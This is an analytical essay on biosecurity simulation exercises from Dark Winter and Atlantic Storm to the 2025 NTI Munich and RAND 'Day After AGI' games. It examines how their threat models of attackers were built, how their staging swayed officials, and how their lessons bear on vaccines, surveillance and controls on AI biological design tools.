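Atlantic Storm's organisers made their smallpox epidemic more realistic by lowering the transmission rate, but this did not make the attack that caused it more likely. A terrorist group still had to obtain the virus, turn it into a weapon and release it in several countries before the police caught them. A scriptwriter can settle all this in a few lines by choosing the attackers, their goal and their abilities, and deciding that they succeed. Security analysts call the assumed attacker, goal, resources and path to harm a "threat model". They expect their colleagues to challenge it, but players agree to accept it during the exercise.

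The agreement does little harm when players are discussing hospital beds. It matters more in recent exercises, where players recommend controls on the AI tools that the fictional attackers used.

### Atlantic Storm, January 2005

By 2005 O'Toole and Inglesby had moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), whose Center for Biosecurity ran the exercise with two partners. Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, played the president, and eleven senior European politicians and diplomats played other leaders. At 9.10 a.m. they received the UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Intelligence Briefing* (2005), which named the attackers as al-Jihad al-Jadid, a small, well-funded and well-educated splinter group of al-Qaeda. In the scenario, Western agencies had been tracking the group for eight months, and three suspected members had died two months earlier in a raid on a small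 laboratory in Pakistan. According to Leitenberg, the briefing material also said that four countries' intelligence services had confirmed the group's contacts with former Soviet weapons scientists.

The organisers had worked out a longer history than the players heard. In it, the group obtained smallpox from a former Soviet weapons facility, and its members studied microbiology at Indian and American universities. They hired a scientist from the old Soviet programme to teach them, and they set up a laboratory disguised as a small brewery in Austria. Vaccinated members then released the virus in six cities over four days, at sites that included Frankfurt airport and the Grand Bazaar in Istanbul.

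By mid-afternoon, the players faced 3,320 cases and a warning of 660,000 victims to come, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox Exercise Poses Big Question*. Relias Media reported a final toll of nearly 90,000 dead.

These figures depend heavily on how many people the attackers infected. At Atlantic Storm's transmission rates, each person infected in the attack leads to about five cases in all (1 + 3 + 0.75 + 0.19 and so on). If the organisers applied those rates everywhere, 660,000 cases would mean that the terrorists infected about 130,000 people. Dark Winter projected 3 million cases from only 3,000 initial infections. By correcting the transmission rate, Atlantic Storm's organisers made the size of the disaster depend more on the terrorists and less on the virus, so any doubts about the terrorists became more important.

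The main lesson was that countries need to cooperate. The UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Atlantic Storm Lessons and Conclusions* (2005) urged them to build systems for a joint response to natural or deliberate epidemics before a crisis occurs. *Take-home lessons of Atlantic Storm* added that each country has an interest in its neighbours' ability to control an epidemic.

### What al-Qaeda could do

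Leitenberg had no quarrel with how the story unfolded after the release. He objected to everything before it, and compared the assumptions with what American forces had found in Afghanistan in late 2001 and with what specialists knew of the Soviet programme:

| What the organisers assumed | Leitenberg's evidence |
|---|---|
| The group got smallpox from a former Soviet weapons facility. | In about 1994 Iran offered generous pay to scientists at the likeliest institute, and none of them went. Its finances and security had improved since then. |
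| Several members had university training in microbiology. | Al-Qaeda had one member with a first degree in biology, and he was under arrest from December 2001. A better-trained helper refused to do laboratory work. |
| One former Soviet scientist taught them to grow four different agents. | Soviet specialists worked in separate teams, and very few would have known how to handle all four. |
| They turned a virus into a weapon. | Nobody had identified any al-Qaeda ability to work with viruses. |
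| They hid the laboratory in a brewery. | Austrian officials license and inspect breweries closely, and the equipment needed for safety would not fit the disguise. |

Leitenberg also asked a former director of a Western biodefence laboratory how long the work would take. He guessed five years for skilled microbiologists who were new to viruses, and between ten years and never for the less competent. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, had said only a state-sponsored group with plenty of money and connections could do it. Leitenberg notes that the organisers knew of Patrick's view, because they had elsewhere cited the sentence next to it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet programme, told a conference in April 2005 that he could not understand why people wrote scenarios around this form of smallpox, which his own programme had considered too dangerous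 for its staff to make.

Leitenberg's case is weakest where it relies on what al-Qaeda had left behind by the end of 2001. A splinter group might have learned more by 2005, and a successful group would try to leave no evidence. Some possible attackers were also skilled. Leitenberg set aside the anthrax letters of 2001 because nobody had then identified the sender. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though the man died before any trial. Still, the organisers' scenario required the group to succeed at every step, and Leitenberg had shown that several steps were hard for people with far more money and training.

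When critics raised these points, O'Toole and Larsen cited a Defense Department project from the late 1990s called BACUS. O'Toole said that about four people, only one with any biological training, had bought what they needed over the Internet and made a harmless stand-in for anthrax without anyone noticing. According to Leitenberg, the team on site numbered eight to ten, many of them with postgraduate degrees and one with a doctorate in microbiology. Four or five experienced weapons specialists checked their work, down to the decimal places. The same people had already done a similar project. The officials in charge wanted to learn what signs such a laboratory would give off, so they made sure the team would succeed. BACUS may show that a skilled team can work unnoticed, but it is not evidence that amateurs could, let alone with a dangerous virus.

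Leitenberg reports, citing the organisers, that the twelve players, whose conclusions made the news, did not know the assumptions about how the terrorists had obtained and made the weapon. This is consistent with the intelligence briefing, which told them that the group was capable and well connected but gave them no account of the weapon's origins that they could examine. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* page lists published documents on the assumptions, including one on the method of attack, so critics could check the threat model.

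They might not have spotted the problems anyway. One had run the World Health Organization and another had been a health minister, but none had experience with biological weapons, and apparently none questioned the scenario's plausibility. Some months later the organisers replayed the scenario for 28 of the 34 members of a congressional committee on homeland security. This time the terrorists also carried out anthrax attacks on major cities, which made them even more capable than the group Leitenberg had found implausible.

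### The plague in TOPOFF

The federal government's TOPOFF exercises had a similar gap. In three of them, held between 2000 and 2005, terrorists released plague. Leitenberg points out that the American and British weapons programmes spent years trying and failing to make a plague weapon that would spread through the air. The Soviet programme apparently succeeded, but only after many more years. In the TOPOFF scenarios, the terrorists had simply "obtained a sample", with no explanation of who it came from or how they had turned it into a weapon.

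Leitenberg thought the writers either did not know about the earlier failures or had chosen to disregard them. Disregarding them is more forgivable than he allows, because TOPOFF's participants were doctors, city officials and emergency workers, and a hospital in Denver does not need to know how terrorists acquired plague. The omission would matter if officials took three TOPOFF exercises about plague as a sign that plague was a likely weapon.

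### Clade X, May 2018

Clade X's designers, led by Eric Toner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, invented both a virus and a terrorist group. According to the center's *Clade X Background* (2018), the group, A Brighter Dawn, began in the United States in the 1990s. It wanted to reverse the damage that overpopulation was doing to the planet, and at first it only held lectures and discussions. The designers modelled it partly on Aum Shinrikyo, but had it succeed in using disease as a weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the real sect attempted at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed.

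The players, ten senior figures acting as the president's advisers, learned about the attackers gradually. At their first meeting, nobody knew where the virus had come from. At the second, set two weeks later, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X exercise presentation slides* (2018) told them that someone had probably engineered it. A Brighter Dawn was well funded and had no history of violence, and one of its American members, who studied the same family of viruses, was missing. The slides added that specially trained virologists with a reasonably equipped laboratory could make such a virus, and that the group had probably been working on it for a long time. At the third meeting the perpetrators were still at large, and the slides for the fourth did not mention them.

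The organisers described the scenario in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X Exercise* (2018) as a mixture of past events and "well-researched fictional elements". In Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation*, Toner said researchers were convinced such a virus could be made and released, but his team would not reveal how they had worked out its design. "We don't want to provide a recipe," he said. The secrecy was responsible, but it meant that outsiders could not examine the scenario as Leitenberg had examined Atlantic Storm. Designers in this position could ask independent specialists to review the details privately and publish a verdict, including any disagreements.

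The virus was moderately contagious, with each patient infecting two or three others, and it killed about one in ten infected people even with good care. The scenario ended with 150 million dead, at least 15 million of them in the United States, and Toner said the toll could reach 900 million if no vaccine worked. At a death rate of one in ten, that would take 9 billion infections, more than the number of people alive in 2018, so the figure assumes that health systems would fail and the death rate would climb.

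The exercise ended with six policy goals, listed in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018). They include making vaccines and drugs for new diseases within months, strengthening public health agencies, and planning how to use every American hospital in a catastrophe. Only two have much to do with the attackers. One is an international strategy for research that increases the risk of a pandemic, and the other is a national security community ready to prevent and detect outbreaks as well as respond to them.

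The second of those goals partly repeats something the designers had written into the story. The players were shown a slide saying that a shortage of biological expertise in the police and intelligence services was holding up the investigation. The shortage may well have been real, but the players did not discover it. They did discover other things for themselves. Global Health NOW's *Clade X* (2018) describes how Julie Gerberding, playing the head of the CDC, a post she had held in real life, argued that banning flights from one country would be ineffective. The others then had to work out how to explain this to a frightened public.

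### The Munich exercise, February 2025

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held its 2025 exercise at the Munich Security Conference with 14 senior figures from government, industry and research. In the scenario, described in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), a pandemic begins in the fictional country of Ankovia in July 2026. The attackers are KILL-9, an extremist group so unhappy with Ankovia that it wants to cause an apocalypse, which its members expect to survive on a well-stocked rural compound. KILL-9 has plenty of money and trained virologists, and it poses as a biotechnology start-up to buy what it needs. Its scientists use AI design tools, programs trained on biological data that can predict or propose the structure of biological molecules.

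In the story, investigators find evidence of these tools at the compound, so the players are told as fact that AI played a part in the attack. In the last of three stages, the players act as an international commission and recommend how to stop anyone from misusing such tools again. They do not manage the epidemic at all, whereas the leaders in Atlantic Storm spent the day deciding about borders and vaccine.

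Severance and colleagues were more open than most designers about where their numbers came from. An appendix lists each input with either a published source or the word "Scenario", which means the designers chose it. The reproduction number of 2.4 comes from real outbreaks of the fictional virus's ancestor, and the 40 per cent reduction due to masks and distancing comes from COVID-19. Together they give a reproduction number of 1.44, so the epidemic keeps growing until a vaccine arrives on day 400, a date the designers chose. They also decided that one infection in ten would be fatal without a ventilator.

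The model produced 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths, though nobody could count them so exactly even in a real pandemic. The death toll depends largely on the assumption that one case in ten is severe. People with mild illness did most of the spreading in the model, so if only one case in a hundred had been severe, about as many people would have been infected. Deaths could not then have exceeded 8.6 million, and would probably have been far fewer because more patients would have got a ventilator. The appendix cites no source on whether attackers could use AI tools to make a virus this severe.

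The report's first finding is that the scenario is plausible and deserves action soon. The participants based this on existing AI tools and those they expected shortly. They said sects like Aum had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities caught them, and that AI might remove the first obstacle. They also thought that, for now, only technically sophisticated people could use AI to make a virus like the fictional one. Some argued that AI could not remove other obstacles, such as a lack of materials or hands-on laboratory experience.

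Their judgement deserves weight because several of them knew the subject well, but they were not an independent panel. One was a former president of NTI, and two came from a company that sells synthetic DNA. The discussion also began with a film in which the attack had already worked. A better test of plausibility would be to give specialists the threat model without the pandemic and ask which step was most likely to fail.

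The participants also rated ways of preventing misuse. They rated "managed access" highest, under which developers check who users are before letting them use the most powerful tools. They thought it moderately to highly effective and feasible, and unlikely to hold back science if done well. They rated controls on training data lowest, because so much biological data is already public. Nobody favoured waiting to see what happened. Severance and colleagues recommended a research programme on safeguards, national AI safety institutes and more support for international forums such as the one NTI set up, though they say these views are their own and not necessarily the players'.

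### RAND's "Viral Uplift" exercises, published April 2026

RAND, which helped invent political gaming in the 1950s, now runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to RAND, participants in each session play members of the National Security Council's top committee, and a simulated national security adviser leads them to a recommendation for the president. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, who included senior officials, analysts and subject specialists.

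The pandemic in this scenario starts when an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes. Several governments and non-state groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The scenario therefore doesn't need a fanatic with a reason to kill millions, the hardest part of KILL-9's story to believe, but its designers still had to assume that AI could produce a pandemic virus. Rich Girven, one of the report's five authors, has described the field as "still largely speculative" and the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback into it. That feedback concerns how officials reason about an imagined crisis, so it cannot show whether AI can produce such a virus.

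RAND ran the scenario ten times, which let it compare how different groups interpreted the same facts. Participants' assessments of the threat and their recommendations depended on a few judgements, including whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological weapons or a "game changer", and whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The scenario did not settle either question, so participants relied on the views they already held. Their highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whichever view was right.

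### The designers' answer

Designers reply to critics such as Leitenberg that an exercise is about the response, so it hardly matters how the outbreak began. In its later retelling of Atlantic Storm, the Center for Health Security asked readers to apply the lessons to all large epidemics, "regardless of pathogen or cause", and mentioned the flu pandemic that governments then feared. Toner said much the same of Clade X, adding that a virus like it could arise naturally. This is a reasonable reply to much of the criticism, because countries that refuse to share vaccine in a deliberate epidemic will probably refuse in a natural one too, as many did during COVID-19.

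But if the cause doesn't matter, the designers could have chosen a natural one. Leitenberg reports that two members of Atlantic Storm's European advisory panel proposed an influenza pandemic, and that the organisers turned them down. The organisers may have refused because they wanted to change minds about terrorism as well as epidemics. *Navigating the Storm* (2005), the official report on the exercise, lists its purposes as showing the challenges leaders would face in a bioterrorism crisis, demonstrating the importance of international cooperation, and increasing interest in biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X* page likewise says that the exercise will educate senior leaders and the public, and distinguishes it from exercises that test an organisation's procedures. Exercises meant to teach people about a danger have to make it believable.

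The organisers also had a better reason to include attackers, because a deliberate epidemic differs from a natural one. Daniel Hamilton, one of Atlantic Storm's directors, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a disease is very different "in the hands of a thinking enemy". Terrorists can strike six cities at once and then attack again, so a government may hold back vaccine that it would otherwise give away. In Clade X, customs officers responded to news of the attack by searching luggage and destroying liquids and powders, which brought air traffic to a halt. Officials would have had no reason to do this in a natural outbreak. The designers can fairly defend including attackers on these grounds, but then they cannot also say that the attackers' abilities are irrelevant.

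### Skills that may spread

Designers can also defend their scenarios with Gerald Epstein's argument that, as biotechnology spreads, terrorists will eventually be able to acquire the necessary skills. This argument does not depend on what any group could do in 2005.

Public predictions from the month of Atlantic Storm were bolder than Epstein's. The Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, told the World Economic Forum that a biological attack was inevitable within ten years. The National Intelligence Council, the CIA's in-house think tank, said that terrorists were likely to use biological agents within 15 years. Nothing close to Atlantic Storm happened in either period. This does not disprove Epstein's claim, which was about ability, because people may acquire a skill that few of them want to use. The predictions may also have led governments to watch more closely. Even so, twenty years is much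 longer than the "several years" for which he thought officials should plan.

Epstein was one of the 14 players at Munich in 2025. By then the participants could point to AI tools that had not existed in 2005, and they agreed that the scientific barriers were falling, which supports the direction of his argument. But they also thought that only sophisticated groups could yet do what KILL-9 did, which suggests that the gap had not closed. The trial described earlier also suggests this, since few novices completed the main laboratory tasks even with the help of AI, although later AI models may be more useful.

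If designers justify an attacker's skills with Epstein's argument that such skills will spread in time, they should set the attack some years in the future and tell the players what has changed. Clade X was set in the present, and O'Toole said after Atlantic Storm that the age of engineered biological weapons was "now". The Munich scenario was set 17 months ahead. Those dates imply that the attackers' abilities already exist or almost do, which Epstein's argument does not show.

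### When a lesson depends on the attacker

One way to test a lesson is to change the attacker and see whether the advice is still worth following:

| Recommendation | Useful in a natural epidemic? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance and early warning (RAND) | Yes | Nothing about attackers |
| Vaccines for new diseases within months (Clade X) | Yes | Nothing about attackers |
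| Plans for sharing vaccine between countries (Atlantic Storm) | Yes | Nothing about attackers |
| More smallpox vaccine (Dark Winter) | No | Someone has the virus, and releases it or lets it escape |
| An international strategy for risky research (Clade X) | No | Laboratories can make a virus that causes a pandemic |
| Managed access to AI design tools (Munich) | No | AI makes the difference between failure and success |

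Leitenberg's criticism barely affects the first three rows, but it is more serious for smallpox vaccine. A modest stockpile can still be worth having even if a release is unlikely, because the vaccine works however the attackers obtained the virus. The case for research controls depends on what laboratories can do and does not require terrorists, since a careful scientist could have an accident with the same virus.

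Controls on AI tools rest on the most specific assumption, because they prevent an attack only if the group could make the weapon with AI but not without it. KILL-9 had both trained virologists and AI tools, so its success does not show which of them mattered.

Suppose that such a group has a 0.3 per cent chance each year of causing the Munich pandemic, with its 60 million deaths, and that without AI the chance would be 0.1 per cent. A perfect control on the tools would remove the difference and save an average of 120,000 lives a year. If the virologists are so good that the chance without AI is 0.28 per cent, the same control would save only 12,000. A surveillance system that halved the deaths would save 90,000 lives a year in both cases, and more if it also caught natural epidemics. The control would therefore save more lives than surveillance in the first case and far fewer in the second,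 although players would watch the same film in both. These probabilities are invented, and the exercise gave its participants no way to replace them with better ones.

The choice of control also depends on the attacker. Checks on who is using a specialised design tool might stop a group like KILL-9, but they would do little about an amateur who relies on a general chatbot. The Munich participants said that measures should distinguish between states, sophisticated groups and less capable people. Some of their other conclusions hold for any attacker. For example, their doubts about restricting pathogen data would apply in a different scenario, because the data is already in public databases. Officials can use an exercise to compare safeguards in this way, even if they cannot use it to measure how much the safeguards are worth.

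Exercise designers could test how much their assumptions affect participants' recommendations. RAND, for example, held ten sessions on one scenario. It could have told half the groups that the virus's makers would have failed without AI and the other half that AI had only saved them a few months, then compared the recommendations.

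## How staging makes an imagined attack feel real

Several politicians and officials who heard about Dark Winter afterwards said that it had alarmed them, although they, unlike the players, had not agreed to accept its script. They were alarmed partly because of how the organisers staged the exercise and later presented it. Some theorists conclude more broadly that fear of a future attack can drive policy whether or not the attack ever comes.

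### Inside the exercise

According to Lakoff, the organisers chose players who knew how officials would react and whose conclusions current officials would be likely to trust. Mock news bulletins showed Americans dying of smallpox and blamed the government, so the players faced public criticism within hours of making a decision. The journalists at the mock press conference, including Judith Miller of the *New York Times*, were rehearsing a story they might one day have to report.

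The script compressed two weeks into two days, gave the players little information and forced some choices that had no good outcome. When the governor of Texas closed the border with Oklahoma, Nunn's national security advisers urged him to take control of the Texas National Guard. He refused because he feared that soldiers protecting their own families would disobey him, and he kept sending Keating out of the room to plead with the Texan governor. A month later, Nunn explained the choice to Congress as his own decision, although the designers had written the dilemma.

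### The July 2001 hearing

A month after the exercise, on 23 July 2001, Nunn, Hamre and other participants testified to a House subcommittee. The transcript is in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Combating Terrorism* (2002). Hamre said he wanted the members to feel that they had been sitting in the players' chairs. He alternated charts with six video clips, and he reminded television viewers that none of it had really happened. At one point he said he was compressing four hours of discussion into three minutes, which left time to describe the disasters but not most of the arguments about them.

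The staging also made one assumption sound like a fact about smallpox. Hamre told the members that each person who caught the disease would probably infect ten more, a rate the designers had chosen.

The chairman, Christopher Shays, said he felt very uneasy. "I felt like I've been in the middle of a movie," he added, and he had asked his staff how it ended. They told him that the organisers had stopped the exercise before anyone got the epidemic under control. He mentioned only two unrealistic details: that Keating happened to be in Washington when the crisis began, and that he stayed there. Shays knew how governors behave, so he could judge that part of the story, but he had no similar experience of smallpox or terrorists' laboratories and did not question those parts.

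Even so, the witnesses did not claim that a smallpox attack was likely. Nunn said the likelihood was "certainly not very great", although he thought some kind of biological attack in the next few years was very probable. He also asked the government to work out which threats were greatest. Margaret Hamburg, who had played the health secretary, wrote in her prepared testimony that Dark Winter represented the extreme end of a continuum of possible outbreaks. Still, the exercise had persuaded them that low odds were no reason to wait, and Nunn said no policymaker could sit through it without deciding to "get off the dime".

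The members who seemed most affected may have needed little persuading. Shays said this was his subcommittee's twentieth hearing or briefing on the issue. Before Hamre played the first clip, Representative Benjamin Gilman said the bombings in New York and Oklahoma City had already turned bioterrorism from a question of "if" into one of "when".

Other witnesses questioned the scenario. William Cugno, the general who commanded Connecticut's National Guard, reported that colleagues who had watched the exercise found it useful but said that it "strayed from reality". Nobody had played the state official who normally runs an emergency for the governor, and the designers had moved quickly past what states could do so that the president would have to act. Even after seeing the exercise in person, Cugno's colleagues judged it by their knowledge of the job. Patricia Quinlisk, Iowa's state epidemiologist,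 said that a national commission on terrorism on which she served wanted the government to concentrate more on likelier attacks with smaller consequences.

### Cheney's briefing and the anthrax letters

Hamre told the July hearing that Vice-President Cheney's office was coordinating a review of biological attacks, and that he would meet Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, the next day. After the 11 September attacks, Libby showed Cheney the Dark Winter video, according to an extract from Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side* published by the radio station WFAE (2008).

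Larsen, one of the exercise's designers, also briefed Cheney at the White House. When Cheney asked what a biological weapon looked like, Larsen showed him a vial of harmless white powder, closely related to anthrax, that he carried in his jacket around Washington. In *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*, an October 2001 wire story in Northern Nevada Business Weekly, Larsen said no security officer had ever questioned him about it.

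The vial gave Cheney good evidence that guards do not notice a small amount of powder, but none about whether al-Qaeda could make such a vial. In the same story, Amy Smithson, a weapons specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objected that learning to fly airliners did not show that terrorists could overcome the technical obstacles to spreading a disease. William Patrick, the weapons veteran whom Leitenberg cites, had used a similar prop in 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *In Test, Anthrax Smuggled to House Hearing* describes how he walked through security with a bottle of powdered anthrax. He was illustrating what a hostile state could do, while Larsen was warning about terrorists.

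The video and the vial may not have been what convinced Cheney, because he had other reasons for alarm. Letters containing anthrax began to arrive within weeks of the September attacks. According to WFAE's extract, the CIA believed that the powder in the letter to Senator Tom Daschle had probably come from al-Qaeda. ABC News' *Cheney Thought He Had Lethal Anthrax Dose* (2008), also based on Mayer's book, says Cheney was convinced in those weeks that he had been exposed himself. In a television interview that October, reported by the Los Angeles Times (2001), he said he suspected a link between the letters and 11 September because of training manuals used by Osama bin Laden's followers.

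Libby's views were older still. *Germ Warfare*, a HuffPost opinion piece by a critic of the administration, cites Miller's book *Germs*, which describes Libby as irritated by the words "probably" and "possibly" in intelligence reports around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The piece also reports that Jerome Hauer, who had played the head of FEMA in Dark Winter, later opposed Libby's plan to offer everyone smallpox vaccine. Hauer had told Congress that a contagious attack would devastate the country. He resisted the exercise's most drastic implication even though he had taken part, while Libby, who knew the exercise mainly from briefings and a video, pressed for it. Their earlier beliefs probably mattered more than how they had encountered the scenario.

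On 25 October 2001, members of a Senate armed services subcommittee watched the presentation before their hearing. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002), the chairman, Mary Landrieu, calls it "riveting" and says that the exercise appeared to have foreshadowed the anthrax letters. The resemblance was slight, since Dark Winter was about thousands of people with a contagious disease, while the letters infected 22 people and killed five of them. Landrieu acknowledged in her written statement that anthrax is neither contagious nor hard to treat if doctors know about the exposure in time.

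Senator Carl Levin, who had also seen the film, asked whether the government should vaccinate everyone, and tried to estimate how many people the vaccine would kill. He assumed a death rate of one in 1,000 and calculated 10,000 deaths among 100 million people. That rate would actually produce 100,000 deaths, but it was far too high. The usual historical estimate is one or two deaths per million first vaccinations, or 100 to 200 among 100 million people. The film had not stopped Levin from weighing the harm the vaccine might do, although he lacked an accurate death rate.

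### Theories of felt threats

In *The Future Birth of the Affective Fact* (2010), the philosopher Brian Massumi points out that a threat concerns something that has not happened, so nothing in the present can prove it false. The fear it causes exists now, however, and people act on it. If the disaster never comes, they can say that it could have happened, and that the enemy would have acted if he had been able to. Massumi's main example is the invasion of Iraq, which President Bush continued to defend after searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons. On this view, the absence of a smallpox attack since 2001 could never prove wrong those who warned of one.

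In *Premediation* (2010), the media scholar Richard Grusin argues that after 11 September American news and entertainment kept presenting possible future disasters so that the public would never again be taken by surprise. In his account, the stories kept people slightly anxious whether or not they came true, and that anxiety made a real catastrophe less of a shock. Landrieu's remark fits this argument, because she treated a different event as the one the exercise had prepared her for.

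The political scientist Marieke de Goede is more interested in what governments do with such stories. In *Beyond Risk* (2008), she argues that premediation makes an imagined future a reason for acting today. If officials picture a plot vividly enough, they may freeze a suspect's money before anyone has committed a crime. She objects that officials use the picture in place of evidence about the suspect, so she does not need to show that the picture is false.

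In her article on the "biological turn" in American defence, Cooper notes that biologists had come to see new diseases as inevitable because microbes never stop evolving. She argues that when defence planners borrowed this idea, they acquired an enemy that could always take a new form, and so a reason for permanent pre-emption. On this account, a government cannot wait for such an enemy to appear, so it tries to get ahead of it by creating new biological possibilities itself. Hamburg similarly told the House that the government could not assume that today's diseases were the threats of the future, and mentioned genetically engineered agents. But she asked for drugs, vaccines and faster diagnosis, and did not propose that anyone make new pathogens.

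*The Time/Space of Preparedness* (2012), by the international relations scholars Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, examines how exercises let people inhabit the "next terrorist attack" before it happens. Participants discuss how to respond and stop considering why an attack might occur or whether politics could prevent it. Gilman's questions support this, since he spent most of his time asking which agency should be in charge. But Representative John Tierney complained that the administration had just withdrawn from talks on enforcing the treaty against biological weapons, and Nunn wanted to find peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. Neither concern came from the scenario, which suggests that an audience may still think about prevention when an exercise leaves it out.

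Monica Schoch-Spana, the most sympathetic of these critics, was a medical anthropologist on the staff of the Johns Hopkins centre that wrote Dark Winter. In *Bioterrorism: US Public Health and a Secular Apocalypse* (2004), she reads the scenarios as stories about the end of the world without the religion. In them, a hidden evil causes a plague, society falls apart, and the nation may save itself if it repents of its neglect and rebuilds its public health system. The July hearing followed this pattern closely. Hamre said that the players had expected to discuss the machinery of government but had ended up asking "how do we save democracy in America". The other witnesses then listed the investments that would help.

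Schoch-Spana's reading also explains why riots are necessary to the story. In *Bioterrorism and the People* (2002), she and Thomas Glass argued that panic is rare in disasters and that planners should treat the public as a capable partner. When smallpox reached New York in 1947, the city vaccinated 500,000 people in a single day, according to the Center for Health Security. The comparison does not rule out violence, because New York could get more vaccine and Dark Winter's crowds could not, but it does show that a crowd at a vaccination clinic is not in itself a sign of collapse.

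### What participants feel and learn

Most of these theorists worked from speeches, policy documents and media coverage, but Anderson and his fellow geographer Peter Adey studied British emergency planning from inside the exercises. In *Affect and Security* (2011), they argue that security does not always work through fear. Organisers try to create the atmosphere of an emergency with maps, clocks and a stream of new messages. But the participants know they are pretending, and much of what they practise is ordinary work, such as sharing information with other agencies and deciding who takes the lead.

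Samimian-Darash reached a similar conclusion in *Practicing Uncertainty* (2016), her study of Turning Point, a series of Israeli national exercises that began in 2007, after the war in Lebanon. The scenario set off incidents that participants had to deal with as they arose, and their responses created further problems that the writers had not planned. She found that the scenario served as neither a prediction nor a warning. In her view, participants were learning to act without knowing what would happen next.

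O'Toole told the Senate that John White, who played the defence secretary in Dark Winter, found the problems of an epidemic so unfamiliar that he needed a good part of the exercise to understand the questions. He said this made his decisions tentative. He had learned that he was ignorant of something he might have to manage, which is useful to know and quite different from feeling dread.

The fieldwork is strong evidence against the idea that exercises in general work by spreading fear. It is weaker evidence about Dark Winter, because the British and Israeli participants were mostly working officials testing their own arrangements. Dark Winter was aimed at senior policymakers, and its organisers made a film for those who had not attended. Fear may matter more when a film is screened in Congress than when officials run an exercise in a council's emergency centre.

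### What would count against the theories

Massumi argues that fear of an event that never happens is still real fear, which no evidence could disprove. His claim that such fear continues to affect people and policy when nothing happens can be tested. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried that terrorists would harm them or their families rose from about a quarter in 2000 to nearly six in ten in early October 2001, then fell to about a third by the end of November. It stayed above its 2000 level for years, which gives some support to Grusin's idea of a constant low anxiety, but the sharp fall shows that people also worry less when attacks do not follow.

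In December 2002 the US government announced that it would offer the smallpox vaccine to about half a million health workers, who had heard the warnings more than most people. About 40,000 accepted. Many of the others worried about side effects or doubted that an attack was coming. If a felt threat were enough to make people act, far more of them would have volunteered. The administration launched the programme anyway, so the theory may explain what leaders do better than what health workers do.

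Researchers could test the effect of staging by showing one group of officials the Dark Winter film and giving another a written brief with the same facts, then asking both how likely an attack is and how much they would spend on preventing one. If the answers matched, the staging would have added nothing. If they differed at first but matched a year later, the effect would have been temporary, and the theorists would need another explanation for lasting policies.

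A feeling can explain what governments do only if it affects what officials say, vote for or spend. This is true even if, as some affect theorists would argue, the feelings they mean operate below conscious opinion, where a questionnaire cannot detect them.

### The case for alarming officials

The designers accept that they wanted a reaction. They argue that no constituency was pressing for action on biological threats, and that busy officials ignore reports but pay attention to a vivid experience. O'Toole denied that the result was fear for its own sake. "Education is actually the best inoculation against fear," she told the senators, adding that enough vaccine, quickly distributed, could take smallpox "off the table" as a weapon of mass destruction.

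Research on persuasion partly supports her. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers with about 27,000 participants. Frightening messages generally changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest amount, and they worked better when they also told people what to do. Most of the studies were about people's own health, so the findings may not apply to a senator voting on a budget. Still, they suggest that Dark Winter's ending worked because the witnesses followed it with a list of remedies. Senator John Warner made a similar point at the October hearing. He said that "we cannot scare America" and asked that the session end on the message that the country could meet the challenge.

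The same method was in use 17 years later, in January 2019, when Inglesby led a shortened Clade X for a health security commission set up by CSIS. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019) lists three serving members of Congress among the players, along with Robert Kadlec, the senior health department official responsible for preparedness. The organisers wanted to show what a pandemic could do and encourage discussion of solutions. Much of the discussion afterwards was about renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main American law on the subject, parts of which had lapsed the previous autumn.

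These players could hardly be called victims of manipulation. They had joined a commission on health security, one of them, Representative Susan Brooks, had already sponsored a bill to renew the act, and Kadlec's own office depended on it. The exercise gave people who agreed with one another a shared experience and a chance to press for something specific, which is a normal part of politics. Like Dark Winter, though, it gave them no way to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

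Emotion can correct the neglect of a problem that deserves attention, but it doesn't show whether the problem deserves it. Quinlisk's smaller, more likely outbreaks would be less dramatic on film. A committee that wanted to use exercises fairly could ask for two, one about a smallpox attack and one about a bad winter of influenza, and show the estimated odds of each alongside the bulletins.

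## From exercises to budgets, vaccines and laboratories

Dark Winter's organisers wanted the government to buy vaccine, strengthen health departments and develop new drugs. The government had started on all three within four years. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters came soon after the exercise and could explain the spending on their own.

### Spending before and after 2001

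Leitenberg puts American spending on biodefence at roughly $150 million a year in 1996 and 1997, $414 million in the 2001 fiscal year and an estimated $7.5 billion in 2005. Congress had settled the 2001 budget before Dark Winter took place, so spending had already nearly tripled.

Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, explained the early growth of preparedness in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999). He traced the national programme that President Bill Clinton launched in 1998 to Iraq's weapons and Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway. The March 1998 exercise, which imagined a virus outbreak on the Mexican border, may also have contributed, as may Richard Preston's thriller about an engineered virus, *The Cobra Event*, which had alarmed the president.

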